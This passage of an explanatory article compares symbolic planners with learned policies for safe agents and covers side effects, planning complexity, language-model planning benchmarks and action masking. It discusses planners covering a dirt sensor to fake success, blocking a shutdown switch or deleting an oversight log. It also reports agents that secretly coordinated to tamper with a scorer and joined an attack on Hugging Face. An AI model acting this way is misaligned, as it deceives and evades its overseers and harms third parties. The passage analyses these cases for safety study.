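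To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues turn the task into a larger planning problem. After reaching its own goal, the planner must work through the list from the resulting state. For each pair, it either finds a plan for the other agent, which carries no penalty, or gives up and incurs one. Minimising the total penalty leads it to the plan that blocks the fewest goals, so minimisation favours safety here.

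They tested the methods on the truck and on problems adapted from planning competitions, choosing ones where agents could get in each other's way. These are the totals for the ten basic problems, leaving out two that only added irrelevant objects:

| Method | Facts changed | Others' plans broken, out of 52 | Others' goals blocked, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fewest changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
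| Fewest broken plans | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Fewest blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer facts did little to help the other agents. In one floor-painting problem, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. The other two methods did much better on the things they were designed to protect, but they were slow. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while minimising blocked goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, not counting the time to set up the larger problem.

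Klassen and colleagues call these results a proof of concept, and the results depend heavily on the choice of problems. They wrote the lists of goals by hand, and the agent protects only the listed goals. They warn that a robot might disrupt its surroundings even more to keep those goals within reach, at the expense of goals that nobody listed. Somebody could also use the technique to find plans that deliberately restrict others. The technique considers only what others can do right after the plan ends, not what happens to them during the plan.

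Asking an agent to prevent all change would be worse. Klassen and colleagues quote a 2016 warning by Amodei and co-authors that an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state would resist changes made by nature and other people. Weld and Etzioni similarly worried about agents that protect people from their own mistakes. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying, and thought it might spend all its time checking for danger instead of doing useful work.

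The same idea exists for reward-trained agents, but there it has a problem that planning avoids. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds a term to the agent's reward when it finishes, based on how well others can expect to do from then on. If the outlook for the others is bad, the agent may have an incentive never to finish. Suppose their expected return is −10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent's own reward is zero. Finishing now adds a penalty of −9, but if the agent waits 20 steps, discounting shrinks this to about −1.1, even though waiting does nothing for the others. The paper shows that the incentive disappears under certain conditions, for example if there is no discounting and every step has a cost. A planner can't choose never to finish, because a sequence of actions that never reaches the goal isn't a plan.

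### When nobody wrote the vocabulary

A planner can detect a side effect only if its action model has a fact for it. The action model for the key-and-door grid has eight facts, none about vases. If the real corridor contains a vase, the agent can knock it over, and no method for counting side effects will detect the change.

A small vocabulary offers some protection because it limits the actions the planner can use. An agent with no "empty file" action can't plan to empty the paper. People who write an action model for a particular task also tend to write the goal with it, so they have at least thought about everything in the model.

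*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) argues that a goal is more likely to have gaps when the planner uses a learned action model. The person who sets the goal may not know every fact in the model, or may misunderstand one. For example, they may not know how small an object has to be to count as "small". Untrained users may also expect the planner to fill in what they left unsaid, as a colleague would. A model with more actions gives the planner more ways to exploit these gaps.

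But a large vocabulary also makes side effects easier to find. If the learned model contains "vase broken", the planner can detect that a plan makes it true, even if the user never mentioned vases. Klassen and colleagues therefore want learning programs to record more of an action's effects than any one task requires. The safe learning methods in the previous section would need recordings that include the vase.

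The planner still has to find out which side effects matter. It could ask the user which facts it may change, or offer several plans and let the user choose. A user who knows about the vase might reject a plan that passes it, even if the action model includes no facts about vases. Users may not have the time or attention to answer questions or compare options for every plan.

### Covering the sensor

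With the right actions in its model, a planner can do something very similar to reward tampering. Suppose a cleaning robot has these actions, and somebody judges its work by a dirt sensor:

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects |
|---|---|---|
| fetch mop | none | robot has mop |
| mop floor | robot has mop | floor clean |
| run sensor | floor clean | sensor reports clean |
| cover sensor | none | sensor reports clean |

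If the goal is "sensor reports clean", backward chaining finds two actions that achieve it, running the sensor and covering it. Running the sensor requires a clean floor, and cleaning the floor requires a mop, so that plan takes three steps, while covering the sensor takes one. A planner that minimises the number of steps therefore covers the sensor, and its plan passes validation.

If the goal is "floor clean", covering the sensor doesn't help, because the agent's model doesn't list a clean floor as an effect of that action, so the agent plans to fetch the mop and use it. This is an advantage over a reward calculated from the sensor, which would be the same whether the floor was clean or the sensor was covered.

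The advantage depends on "floor clean" meaning that the floor is clean, and learning can undermine this. Suppose the robot learns its action model from recordings that take "floor clean" from the dirt sensor. In one recording, somebody drops a cloth over the sensor, so the recording wrongly shows the floor becoming clean. The method from the previous section then lists "floor clean" as an effect of covering the sensor. The robot will cover the sensor to achieve "floor clean", and inspecting the goal will not reveal the problem.

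### The off switch

An instrumental subgoal is a goal that an agent pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal. Getting the key is an instrumental subgoal on the grid. Staying switched on can become one in the same way, even if the agent has no built-in drive to survive.

The subgoal of staying on doesn't arise in classical planning as described so far, because only the agent changes anything and the robot starts on and stays on. It does arise if, in the action model, a caretaker turns the robot off at six o'clock unless the switch is blocked, and mopping takes until seven. Using the same method as for the locked door, the planner works backwards from "floor clean" and finds that the robot has to be on at seven. That requires blocking the switch before six, so the plan sends the robot to the switch.

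Once a robot has finished mopping a floor, that goal gives it no further reason to avoid being switched off. A limited goal therefore gives an agent less reason to resist shutdown than a reward that keeps coming in for as long as it runs. Uncertainty weakens this advantage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the caretaker turns the robot off before it finishes. Blocking the switch would raise its chance of success from 90% to 100%, so a planner that maximises the probability of success will block it, even for a job that takes five minutes. A planner that accepts any plan with at least an 85% chance of success doesn't need to block the switch, but it may still choose a plan that does.

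A designer can leave "block switch" out of the action model so that no plan will contain it. But ordinary actions can also interfere with oversight. Suppose the operators of the file-management program keep a log of everything it does, and the log is the largest file on the disk. Deleting the log would free more space than deleting any other file, and would require only the "delete file" action.

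The designer can make "the switch is blocked" or "the log is gone" an avoid condition, or ask for a certificate proving that no plan leads to either state. Both methods depend on the action model, but neither has an easy equivalent for a learned policy. The plan also lists the trip to the switch before the robot sets off, so a person who reads it has a chance to intervene.

### Agents that went after their scorer

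A case from July 2026 shows that agents can take harmful actions in pursuit of a score. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its language-model agents, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later sent staff to investigate. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages and organised large joint projects to fool or tamper with the automatic scorer. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

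OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models, but the evidence doesn't show whether the reward caused the agents' misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. This incident happened during an evaluation, so passing may have earned the agents no reward at the time, even if training had taught them to seek one.

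A planner with the goal "scorer reports a pass" could have found the same kind of plan if its action model had included ways to tamper with the scorer. If it had been restricted to legitimate steps, it would have found no plan for the impossible tasks. That restriction would have prevented the attack whether the agent had a reward or a goal. But somebody would have had to write an action model for the hacking tasks, in which the agents could do anything that their computers and the network allowed.

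### Proving that an action is permitted

The constraints so far allow every action that nobody has ruled out. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) instead proposes that a robot should act only if it can prove that the action is ethically permissible. The proof uses deontic logic, which adds ideas such as "ought" and "may" to ordinary logic, and an ethical code that people have chosen and written in that logic. If the robot can't reach a verdict, it must stop and consult people.

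This default is safer because the agent couldn't empty the paper until somebody added a rule from which it could prove that doing so was permissible. But an overly broad rule, such as "the agent may change files to free space", would let it empty the paper.

Their example is a hospital with two robots. The first looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off, so that the patient's organs could go to five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. Bringsjord and colleagues compare four codes:

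| Code | First robot | Second robot | Can the program prove the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | ought to end life support | no rule | no |
| J* | ought to end life support | ought to delay the painkiller | no |
| O | no rule | ought not to delay the painkiller | no |
| O* | ought not to end life support | ought not to delay the painkiller | yes |

In the best outcome, both patients get their treatment. For each code, the program assumes that the robots meet their obligations and tries to prove that this outcome follows. Code O was written with good intentions but doesn't cover life support, so the proof fails. The goal of freeing disk space has the same kind of gap, but here the failed proof reveals it before anybody gets hurt.

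The logic works with a harmful code as well as a humane one. From the code J*, the same assumptions lead to a proof that the first robot will end life support and the second will withhold the painkiller. Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice of code to human overseers and express no preference between ethical theories. People also decided which outcome counts as best. The proof shows that the robots' behaviour follows from the code, but the overseers have to judge whether the code is good.

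Even a good code can cause trouble when people break it. Bringsjord and colleagues give a version of a paradox published by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1963:

1. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation.
2. It ought to be the case that if he operates, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
4. He doesn't operate.

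This situation is ordinary, but in standard deontic logic the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. In that logic, these conclusions form a contradiction, from which anything follows. A robot that reasoned this way could prove any action permissible if even one surgeon neglected his duty. Other deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt them for machines.

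They also expected speed to be a problem, but thought theorem provers would be fast enough, since describing a robot's ethical code, general knowledge and surroundings would probably take no more than four million formulas. They had no solution for situations in which people can't write down an ethical code, and recommended that engineers not build robots for life-or-death work in those situations.

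## How do symbolic planners scale compared with learned policies?

Bringsjord and colleagues were right to worry about speed, but the main problem is the number of states a planner has to search, not the number of formulas. Each fact added to an action model can double the number of states. No known method copes with this growth in the worst case, but many practical problems are much easier. Until about 2025, learned systems were far worse than planners at problems with a ready-made action model. The best language models now solve about as many of these problems as the best general-purpose planners, but they need far more computing power and can't guarantee that a plan is valid.

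### Why planning gets hard

Each fact is either true or false, so n facts allow 2ⁿ combinations. The eight facts of the key-and-door grid allow 256, and the agent can reach only ten of those. Thirty facts allow more than a billion.

Plans can also get very long. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,048,575 for twenty. Even a planner that never made a wrong choice would need time to write out every move.

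Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a polynomial-time algorithm for planning would give one for every other problem in PSPACE. Most researchers assume that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved that they can't be solved in polynomial time.

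Planning is in this class because a program can search for a plan without storing many states at once. To check whether N steps are enough to get from one state to another, it tries every state as the midpoint and repeats the check on each half with N/2 steps. With 20 facts, it never has to halve more than 20 times, so it stores only about 20 midpoints at once, but it may have to make around 2⁴²⁰ checks. A breadth-first search is far quicker because it visits each of the million or so states at most once, but it has to store the states it has visited.

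Bylander also showed that planning is as hard as any problem in the class by translating an arbitrary computation into a planning problem. Each action represents one step of the computer at one place in its memory, and a plan exists only if the computation ends in a particular way. A planner that was fast on every problem could therefore quickly determine the result of any computation that fits in limited memory.

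Planning is still PSPACE-complete when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Its complexity is unknown when the limit is one of each. That case is NP-complete if the maximum length of the shortest plan grows only polynomially with the number of facts. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, found that the shortest plan never needs more than 29 actions with five facts, or 39 with six. The calculation for six facts took about two weeks on one processor core.

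Removing delete effects, as in the delete relaxation, makes a much bigger difference. If no precondition requires a fact to be false, each round either adds at least one new fact or ends the search, so a problem with n facts takes at most n rounds.

Finding the shortest plan is still hard. Bylander proved that it is NP-hard even when actions have no preconditions and three add effects each. For example, if a robot has a shopping list and each shop sells three of the items, it can easily check whether the shops stock everything between them, but finding the smallest number of shops to visit is hard. If each shop sold only two items, the robot could find that number in polynomial time.

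### Numbers and uncertainty

If a model includes a quantity with no upper limit, such as the fuel in a depot, it has infinitely many states. A search may then never run out of new states, so the planner may never report that no plan exists. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* that some versions of PDDL are undecidable, which means no program can give the right answer for every problem. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) worked out in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* conditions under which planning is undecidable even with STRIPS-style actions. A designer can avoid the difficulty by capping the fuel at, say, 100 units, but each additional tank then multiplies the number of states by 101.

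Planning also gets harder when an agent doesn't know which state it is in, because it has to keep track of a set of possible states. The ten reachable states of the grid form 1,023 such sets, and the 256 combinations of its eight facts form about 10⁷⁷. The plan may also need a separate branch for each possible sensor reading. Ten yes-or-no readings in a row could require 1,024 branches.

### Why practical problems are often easier

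These results apply to the hardest possible problems. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) collects proven results on the standard test domains, which are types of problem such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels. In 20 of them, a trivial polynomial-time method finds a plan, usually because it can deal with one goal at a time. For blocks, it can put everything on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. This never takes more than two moves per block and avoids the Sussman anomaly, though the plan may be longer than necessary.

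A domain's worst-case complexity can also be a poor guide to how hard its typical problems are. Steering aircraft around an airport is PSPACE-complete, but the proof relies on an airport so crowded that the planes have to shuffle past one another an enormous number of times. Real airports have plenty of room, and planners solve typical airport problems more easily than they solve the problem of restoring power to a faulty electricity network, even though the network problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. That algorithm is complicated, and a general-purpose planner is unlikely to find it.

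Researchers have proved why heuristics work well in some domains. In 13 of the 30 domains they analysed, a planner that follows the exact delete-relaxation estimate never gets stuck in a state where every way forward looks worse at first. The estimate is least reliable where the agent can reach a dead end that the estimate doesn't reveal, as with the breaking key in the criticism of Patrascu's method.

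Some engineered systems are easy to plan for because of how their parts depend on each other. Brafman and Domshlak (2011) study this in *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* using a causal graph, which has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the second depends on the value of the first. In their spacecraft example, two switches control a driver, which controls a valve, so the arrows run from the switches to the driver to the valve. The arrows for the key-and-door grid form a loop, because the agent's position affects whether it can get the key, the key affects whether it can open the door, and the door affects where the agent can go.

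If there are no loops and every action can be undone, a planner can deal with the valve first and then return the driver and switches to wherever the goal requires them. Burton, a planner for the engine of the Deep Space 1 probe, relied on this. It chose one action at a time without looking far ahead, so its designers allowed only reversible actions to avoid dead ends. Brafman and Domshlak proved that some loop-free problems can be solved in polynomial time even with irreversible actions, but others remain hard. Even when all actions are reversible, the shortest plan for a loop-free problem can be exponentially long.

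People also simplify problems when they write them down for planners. In a competition problem about oil pipelines, the modellers divided the oil into fixed batches because they doubted that planners could handle realistic quantities. In the electricity problem, they assumed that the planner has full information about the network's state and that the switches always work. A planner's good results on these problems therefore depend partly on simplifications that people made beforehand.

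### Two ways to pay

A planner has to search every time it gets a new problem, and someone has to build its action model. A learned policy does most of its computation during training and may then choose an action in a fraction of a second. If training takes 100 hours and a planner needs 30 seconds per problem, the policy starts to save time after about 12,000 problems, provided it also works on the new ones.

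If somebody moves the key on the two-by-three grid, the planner reads the new starting state and finds a new plan. The Q-learning agent's table of values is for the old grid, so the agent may have to learn again. Tables also have the same problem as planners with the rapid growth in the number of states. The grid with 100 cells and 20 keys has almost 105 million states, and a Q-learning agent would need a row for each one it might visit.

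A neural network uses similar situations to estimate values for ones it has never seen, so it doesn't need a huge table with a value for every situation. This lets a learned policy act in problems that are too large to search, where a planner usually runs out of time and returns nothing. But nobody knows in advance whether the policy's next estimate will be any good.

### 360 new problems

Language models differ in that their training is already done and covers far more than planning. In early 2025, they were still poor planners. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from past planning competitions. The best two solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all but two problems.

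Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) got very different results with newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They wrote 45 new problems in each of eight competition domains, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Some problems had up to 477 blocks or needed plans of over 1,000 steps. The blocks problems in PlanBench, an earlier test for language models, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

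The language models got the action model and the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt per problem and no tools. The planners had 30 minutes, one processor core and 8 GiB of memory for each problem. Corrêa and colleagues checked the models' plans with VAL and discarded any that were invalid. The table gives each system's coverage, the number of problems for which it found a valid plan:

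| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
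| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport (delivering parcels) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| All 360 problems | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

The first three systems are planners. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, and LAMA is a common baseline. Older language models did much worse than GPT-5, with GPT-3.5 solving no problems and GPT-4.1 solving 20.

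Gemini's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, but 15 fewer in Rovers alone. Using the best planner in each domain would have solved 253 problems, more than Gemini's total, but nobody could have known in advance which planner to pick. Running both Gemini and Scorpion Maidu on every problem would have solved at least 279.

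In the Spanner domain, an agent walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, which it must tighten using spanners it finds on the way. Each spanner works only once, so the solution is to pick up every one. But in the delete relaxation a spanner never wears out, so one seems enough for all the nuts. A planner that follows this estimate tends to walk past the rest, and it can't go back for them when it reaches the gate. The language models, by contrast, seem to have found the simple strategy of picking up every spanner and repeated it as often as necessary.

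Rovers has no such simple pattern. Several vehicles have to collect samples, take pictures and send data, and each has different equipment. A planner tracks all this routinely because it computes the exact state after every action. A language model has to track the state correctly over hundreds of steps of text, and a single mistake makes the whole plan invalid.

### Scrambled names

Words like "truck" and "deliver" might help a language model without it doing much planning, so Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings and reran the test. A planner doesn't use the meaning of names, so renaming them doesn't change its results.

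| Model | Original names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro still came within three problems of the best planner. Its written reasoning often identified the domain, for example from rules that described pushing things around a grid. This happened only in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, where solutions to similar problems in its training data may have helped. It lost seven problems in those four domains and seven in the other four, so recognition can't be the main reason it did so well.

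The planners need far less computing power than the language models. They usually found their plans within seconds on a single core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs specialised processors with more than 1,000 GiB of memory, at least 125 times as much as each planner had. According to Corrêa and colleagues, language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners even when they solve as many problems. If the number of states doubles with each added fact, giving the planners a similar amount of memory would let them handle only a few more facts.

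When a sound planner fails, it gives the robot no plan, which is usually safer than giving it an invalid one, as a learned model can. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems with their original names. The validator kept invalid plans from counting as successes, and it could also stop a robot from carrying them out. Without a validator, the robot would have no way to tell an invalid plan from a valid one.

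### Tests of newer models

Models have improved since then, but the newer tests are harder to compare. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains, taking about 102 seconds on average. Fast Downward, with a five-minute limit, solved 13 in one domain and 7 in the other, but the experimenters had chosen problems that are hard for classical planners. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2's success rate ranged from 6.2% to 64.2% across three domains, one of which used misleading names. A model's score on one set of problems therefore can't be taken as its general planning ability.

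In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested seven models in October 2026, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Each model had to work out how to slide numbered tiles around a four-by-four board into the right order, and write out the whole solution at once, without tools or feedback. Each model had three attempts at each of 320 boards, which had known shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves.

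| Model | Reached the goal | Found a shortest solution | Made an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 3.4% |

The three best models also solved every board in a harder set that needs 50 or 60 moves, but Astra used about 71 more moves than necessary on average. Corrêa and colleagues likewise say that planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

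Cheng and Ling didn't include a planner. One would probably do very well, because every board they chose has a solution in which each move reduces the tiles' total distance from their places by one. A planner that uses this total as its heuristic can ignore any move that increases it and still find a shortest solution.

A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that a model's plans will always be valid. If a model makes no illegal moves in 960 independent attempts, its true rate of invalid plans could still be about 0.3%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger here because each board appeared three times, so the attempts weren't fully independent. An error rate this low would be good enough for many purposes, but if a machine makes thousands of plans a day, it would still be worth running a validator, which takes very little compute by comparison.

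*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) found that language models did worse when they acted step by step than when they planned in advance. The study described 50 problems in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The best system solved 78% of the solvable problems when it wrote a complete plan first. When agents could take one action at a time and look at the current state whenever they liked, the best solved only 40%.

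This is odd, because acting step by step was not the harder task. An agent could read the description, work out a full plan and then carry it out. The agents mostly acted without looking, and most failed attempts ended when an agent tried an action whose preconditions weren't met. They also recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable problems. At least one of the four models was small and old (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite), so the strongest current models may do much better.

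### Learned guidance for a sound planner

Researchers can also keep the planner and have a language model write part of it. For each domain, Chen and colleagues asked models to write a Python program that takes a state as input and returns the next action. Such a program is called a general policy because it is meant to work for any number of blocks or parcels. They kept the program that did best on ten small practice problems and tested it on much larger ones.

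Before each step, ordinary planning software lists the valid actions, and the policy has to choose from that list. If a bug makes the policy choose anything else, the software picks a valid action at random. Any plan that reaches the goal is therefore valid in the planning model, however bad the language model's code is. This all happens in simulation, so a mistake does no damage.

They also had models write heuristics for a search to follow. Each method had 30 minutes per problem:

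| Method | Problems solved, out of 900 |
|---|---|
| Search with a standard delete-relaxation heuristic | 430 |
| Search with a heuristic learned from graphs | 502 |
| LAMA | 557 |
| Search with a heuristic written by a language model | 397 |
| Policy written by a language model | 563 |
| Policy alone or combined with search, whichever did better in practice | 630 |

The policies solved every problem in six domains and none in Floortile or Sokoban. One would expect this if the language model either finds a general strategy for a domain or finds none. With such a strategy, the program needs no search, so problem size hardly matters. In the other domains, it can keep acting forever because nothing guarantees that it will reach the goal. Some of its parcel-delivery plans were up to 100 times worse than LAMA's, partly because the policy kept undoing its own actions.

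The language model writes only one program per domain, which takes much less computation than asking it for every plan. The models in this test, which included Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also fairly weak by current standards. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) applies the same approach to planners that use recipes to break large tasks into smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote heuristics that solved 148 of 180 problems. In five of the six domains, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 failed to produce a heuristic that would run.

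The graph-based heuristic in the table represents a state as a network, with objects as points and facts as links between them. The program labels each point according to its neighbours, then repeats the process using the new labels. It learns from solved problems, without using a language model, how the labels relate to the distance from the goal. Because the same procedure works on a network of any size, the heuristic can be trained on problems with five blocks and then used on problems with a hundred.

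Graph neural networks work in a similar way but learn how to combine the labels, and researchers have trained them to choose actions directly as general policies. Both methods can miss differences that depend on the shape of the whole network. For example, they cannot distinguish six identical rooms in one ring from two separate rings of three, because every room has exactly two neighbours in both layouts. Yet a robot could walk between any two rooms only in the single ring. A planner that uses either method as a heuristic can recover by searching further, whereas a policy acting on its own may choose the wrong action.

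### When nobody has written the rules

All these tests start with an action model, which a planner needs, but many tasks don't come with one. The 2021 NetHack Challenge is a well-known comparison on such a task. NetHack is an old computer game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time, with hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and death is permanent. Teams entered both hand-written bots and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

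The hand-written bots won by a large margin, though none came close to finishing the game. They relied on strategies that experienced players had coded, such as when to fight, eat or run away. They had no complete action model or proof that their actions would lead to the goal, so the result was hardly a victory for planning by proof, even if it is sometimes taken as one for symbolic AI. It does show how valuable expert knowledge is when rewards are rare and a mistake ends the game. But the result is five years old and predates today's language-model agents, so it isn't good evidence about which approach would win now.

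In board games, learning and search work best together. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs. Its neural network identifies promising moves and evaluates positions, while a search looks ahead using the exact rules. The search considers only legal moves, so AlphaZero never makes an illegal one. Learning replaced human-written methods for evaluating positions, but people still supplied the rules of each game.

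Learned policies have a clearer advantage in fast physical control. In 2023, researchers in Zurich reported that a drone trained by reinforcement learning in simulation had beaten three champion pilots in races. Lists of preconditions and effects are poorly suited to describing airflow around a propeller, and a drone has no time to search for a plan each time it adjusts its motors. Learning has also worked very well for walking robots, where the useful facts about balance and grip are hard to put into words.

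For longer tasks, a robot can use a planner to choose the steps and learned policies to carry them out. The planner might return the six steps of the key-and-door plan, with one policy for walking and another for turning the key. Each policy corresponds to an action in the planner's model, and somebody has to state or learn that action's preconditions and effects. The planner can prove that the steps fit together, but not that the robot will succeed in turning the key.

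## Can a reward-trained agent be given the same guarantee?

In the robot just described, a planner chooses the steps and learned policies carry them out. A designer can instead have a learned policy choose the actions and a separate program block any that break explicit rules. If this program has the same rules and facts as a planner, the reward-trained agent also takes no invalid actions, even while it is still learning. The agent lacks the planner's proof that it will reach the goal. But with a good model of its surroundings, it can have a guarantee against some kinds of harm, which checking preconditions doesn't provide.

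### Masking invalid actions

An action mask sits between the policy and the environment. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and let m(s, a) be 1 if the preconditions of a hold in s and 0 if they don't. The masked policy is

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · m(s, a) / Σ π(a′|s) · m(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′. Invalid actions get probability zero, and the division makes the other probabilities add up to 1 again. At the start on the two-by-three grid, an untrained agent that chooses at random goes from six options to two:

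| Action at A, without the key | Valid? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| down to K | yes | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| right to B | yes | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| up | no | 1/6 | 0 |
| left | no | 1/6 | 0 |
| pick up key | no | 1/6 | 0 |
| open door | no | 1/6 | 0 |

The same filter works for a Q-learning agent, which stores value estimates rather than probabilities. The agent chooses only among valid actions, both when it explores and when it takes the action with the highest estimate. The maximum in its update rule should also cover only valid actions. For example, if every step has a reward of -1, the estimates for actions the agent has tried become negative, while the estimates for invalid actions stay at zero because it can never try them. An unfiltered maximum would then come from an invalid action.

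With the mask, the agent never takes an invalid action, even in its first episode. It still moves at random until it first reaches G, but this takes 22 actions on average instead of 84, because the mask removes the 62 that did nothing. The agent also has much less to learn, because only 15 of the 54 numbers in its table belong to valid actions.

The mask gives the agent the validity part of the soundness theorem. For this it needs only the actions' preconditions, whereas a planner also needs their effects. The agent doesn't need a list of effects because it observes the new state after each action. If the door swings open and pushes the agent back to A, the mask at the next step is the one for A. However, the agent has to read the facts correctly before every action, while a planner may need only the facts at the start.

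The mask only checks whether the next action is valid, so it would let the agent on the ledge jump down to the key. At the bottom no action is valid and the formula divides by zero, so the designer has to add a "do nothing" action or stop the run.

A learned agent can get the rest of the planner's guarantee if the designer has a full action model, including effects. The designer runs the masked policy inside the model until it reaches G, gives the recorded sequence of actions to a validator, and lets the real agent move only if the sequence passes. The theorem doesn't depend on how the plan was found, so it applies to this plan just as it would to a planner's. However, the policy may never reach G in the model.

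### Learning to read the facts

A mask works on the grid because the agent knows which facts are true. An agent with a camera first has to work them out from the image. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026), agents learned to do this while also learning from reward.

One of Han and colleagues' tests is a small Sudoku puzzle with handwritten digits. The agent sees an image of the board and fills in one cell at a time. Han and colleagues supplied the rules, such as that the agent may write a 3 in a cell only if there is no 3 in the same row or column. They didn't tell the agent which digits the image showed. After each move, it learned only whether the move had broken a rule.

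A neural network uses the image to assign a probability to each possible set of facts. Sets that can't be true, such as one with two numbers in the same cell, always get zero probability. The agent takes the most probable set, checks every action's preconditions against it and masks the invalid actions. The agent can generalise from very little feedback. After training on one forbidden move, it also became less likely to make three related ones. An agent trained with a method that only penalised violations learned to avoid just the move it had seen.

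The table shows the share of training episodes in which the agent broke at least one rule. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method without a mask, and PLPG is an earlier method that learns a softer mask.

| Task | PPO | PLPG | Han and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Sudoku from images, 5 × 5 | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |
| Placing 10 queens on a chessboard | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
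| Colouring a graph (second of four) | 100% | 18.7% | 0.7% |

Across all 16 tasks, the new method's figure was between 0.1% and 6.1%. It can't be zero, because the agent learns to read the board partly from moves that turn out to be forbidden. Early in training, both the network and the mask are little better than guessing. Forbidden moves do no harm in Sudoku, but a robot that handles medicine would need to do this part of its learning in a simulator, and it might then read real images less well than simulated ones. As in the household experiment with *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, the rules are correct and the errors come from grounding.

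### Where to put the rules

Even if the designer has both the rules and reliable facts, it matters when the agent uses them. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) compared three designs with the same hand-written preconditions. In each, a learned policy handles movement, and the rules cover actions that change the world, such as picking up a key or opening a door.

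| Design | During training | After training | Can it take an invalid action that the rules cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The agent learns without the rules | A program blocks invalid actions, and takes a valid one for the agent if there is exactly one | no |
| Enforcer | A program takes each action as soon as it is valid, and the agent learns only to move | The same | no |
| Learner | A neural network learns to imitate the rules | The network acts without a check | yes |

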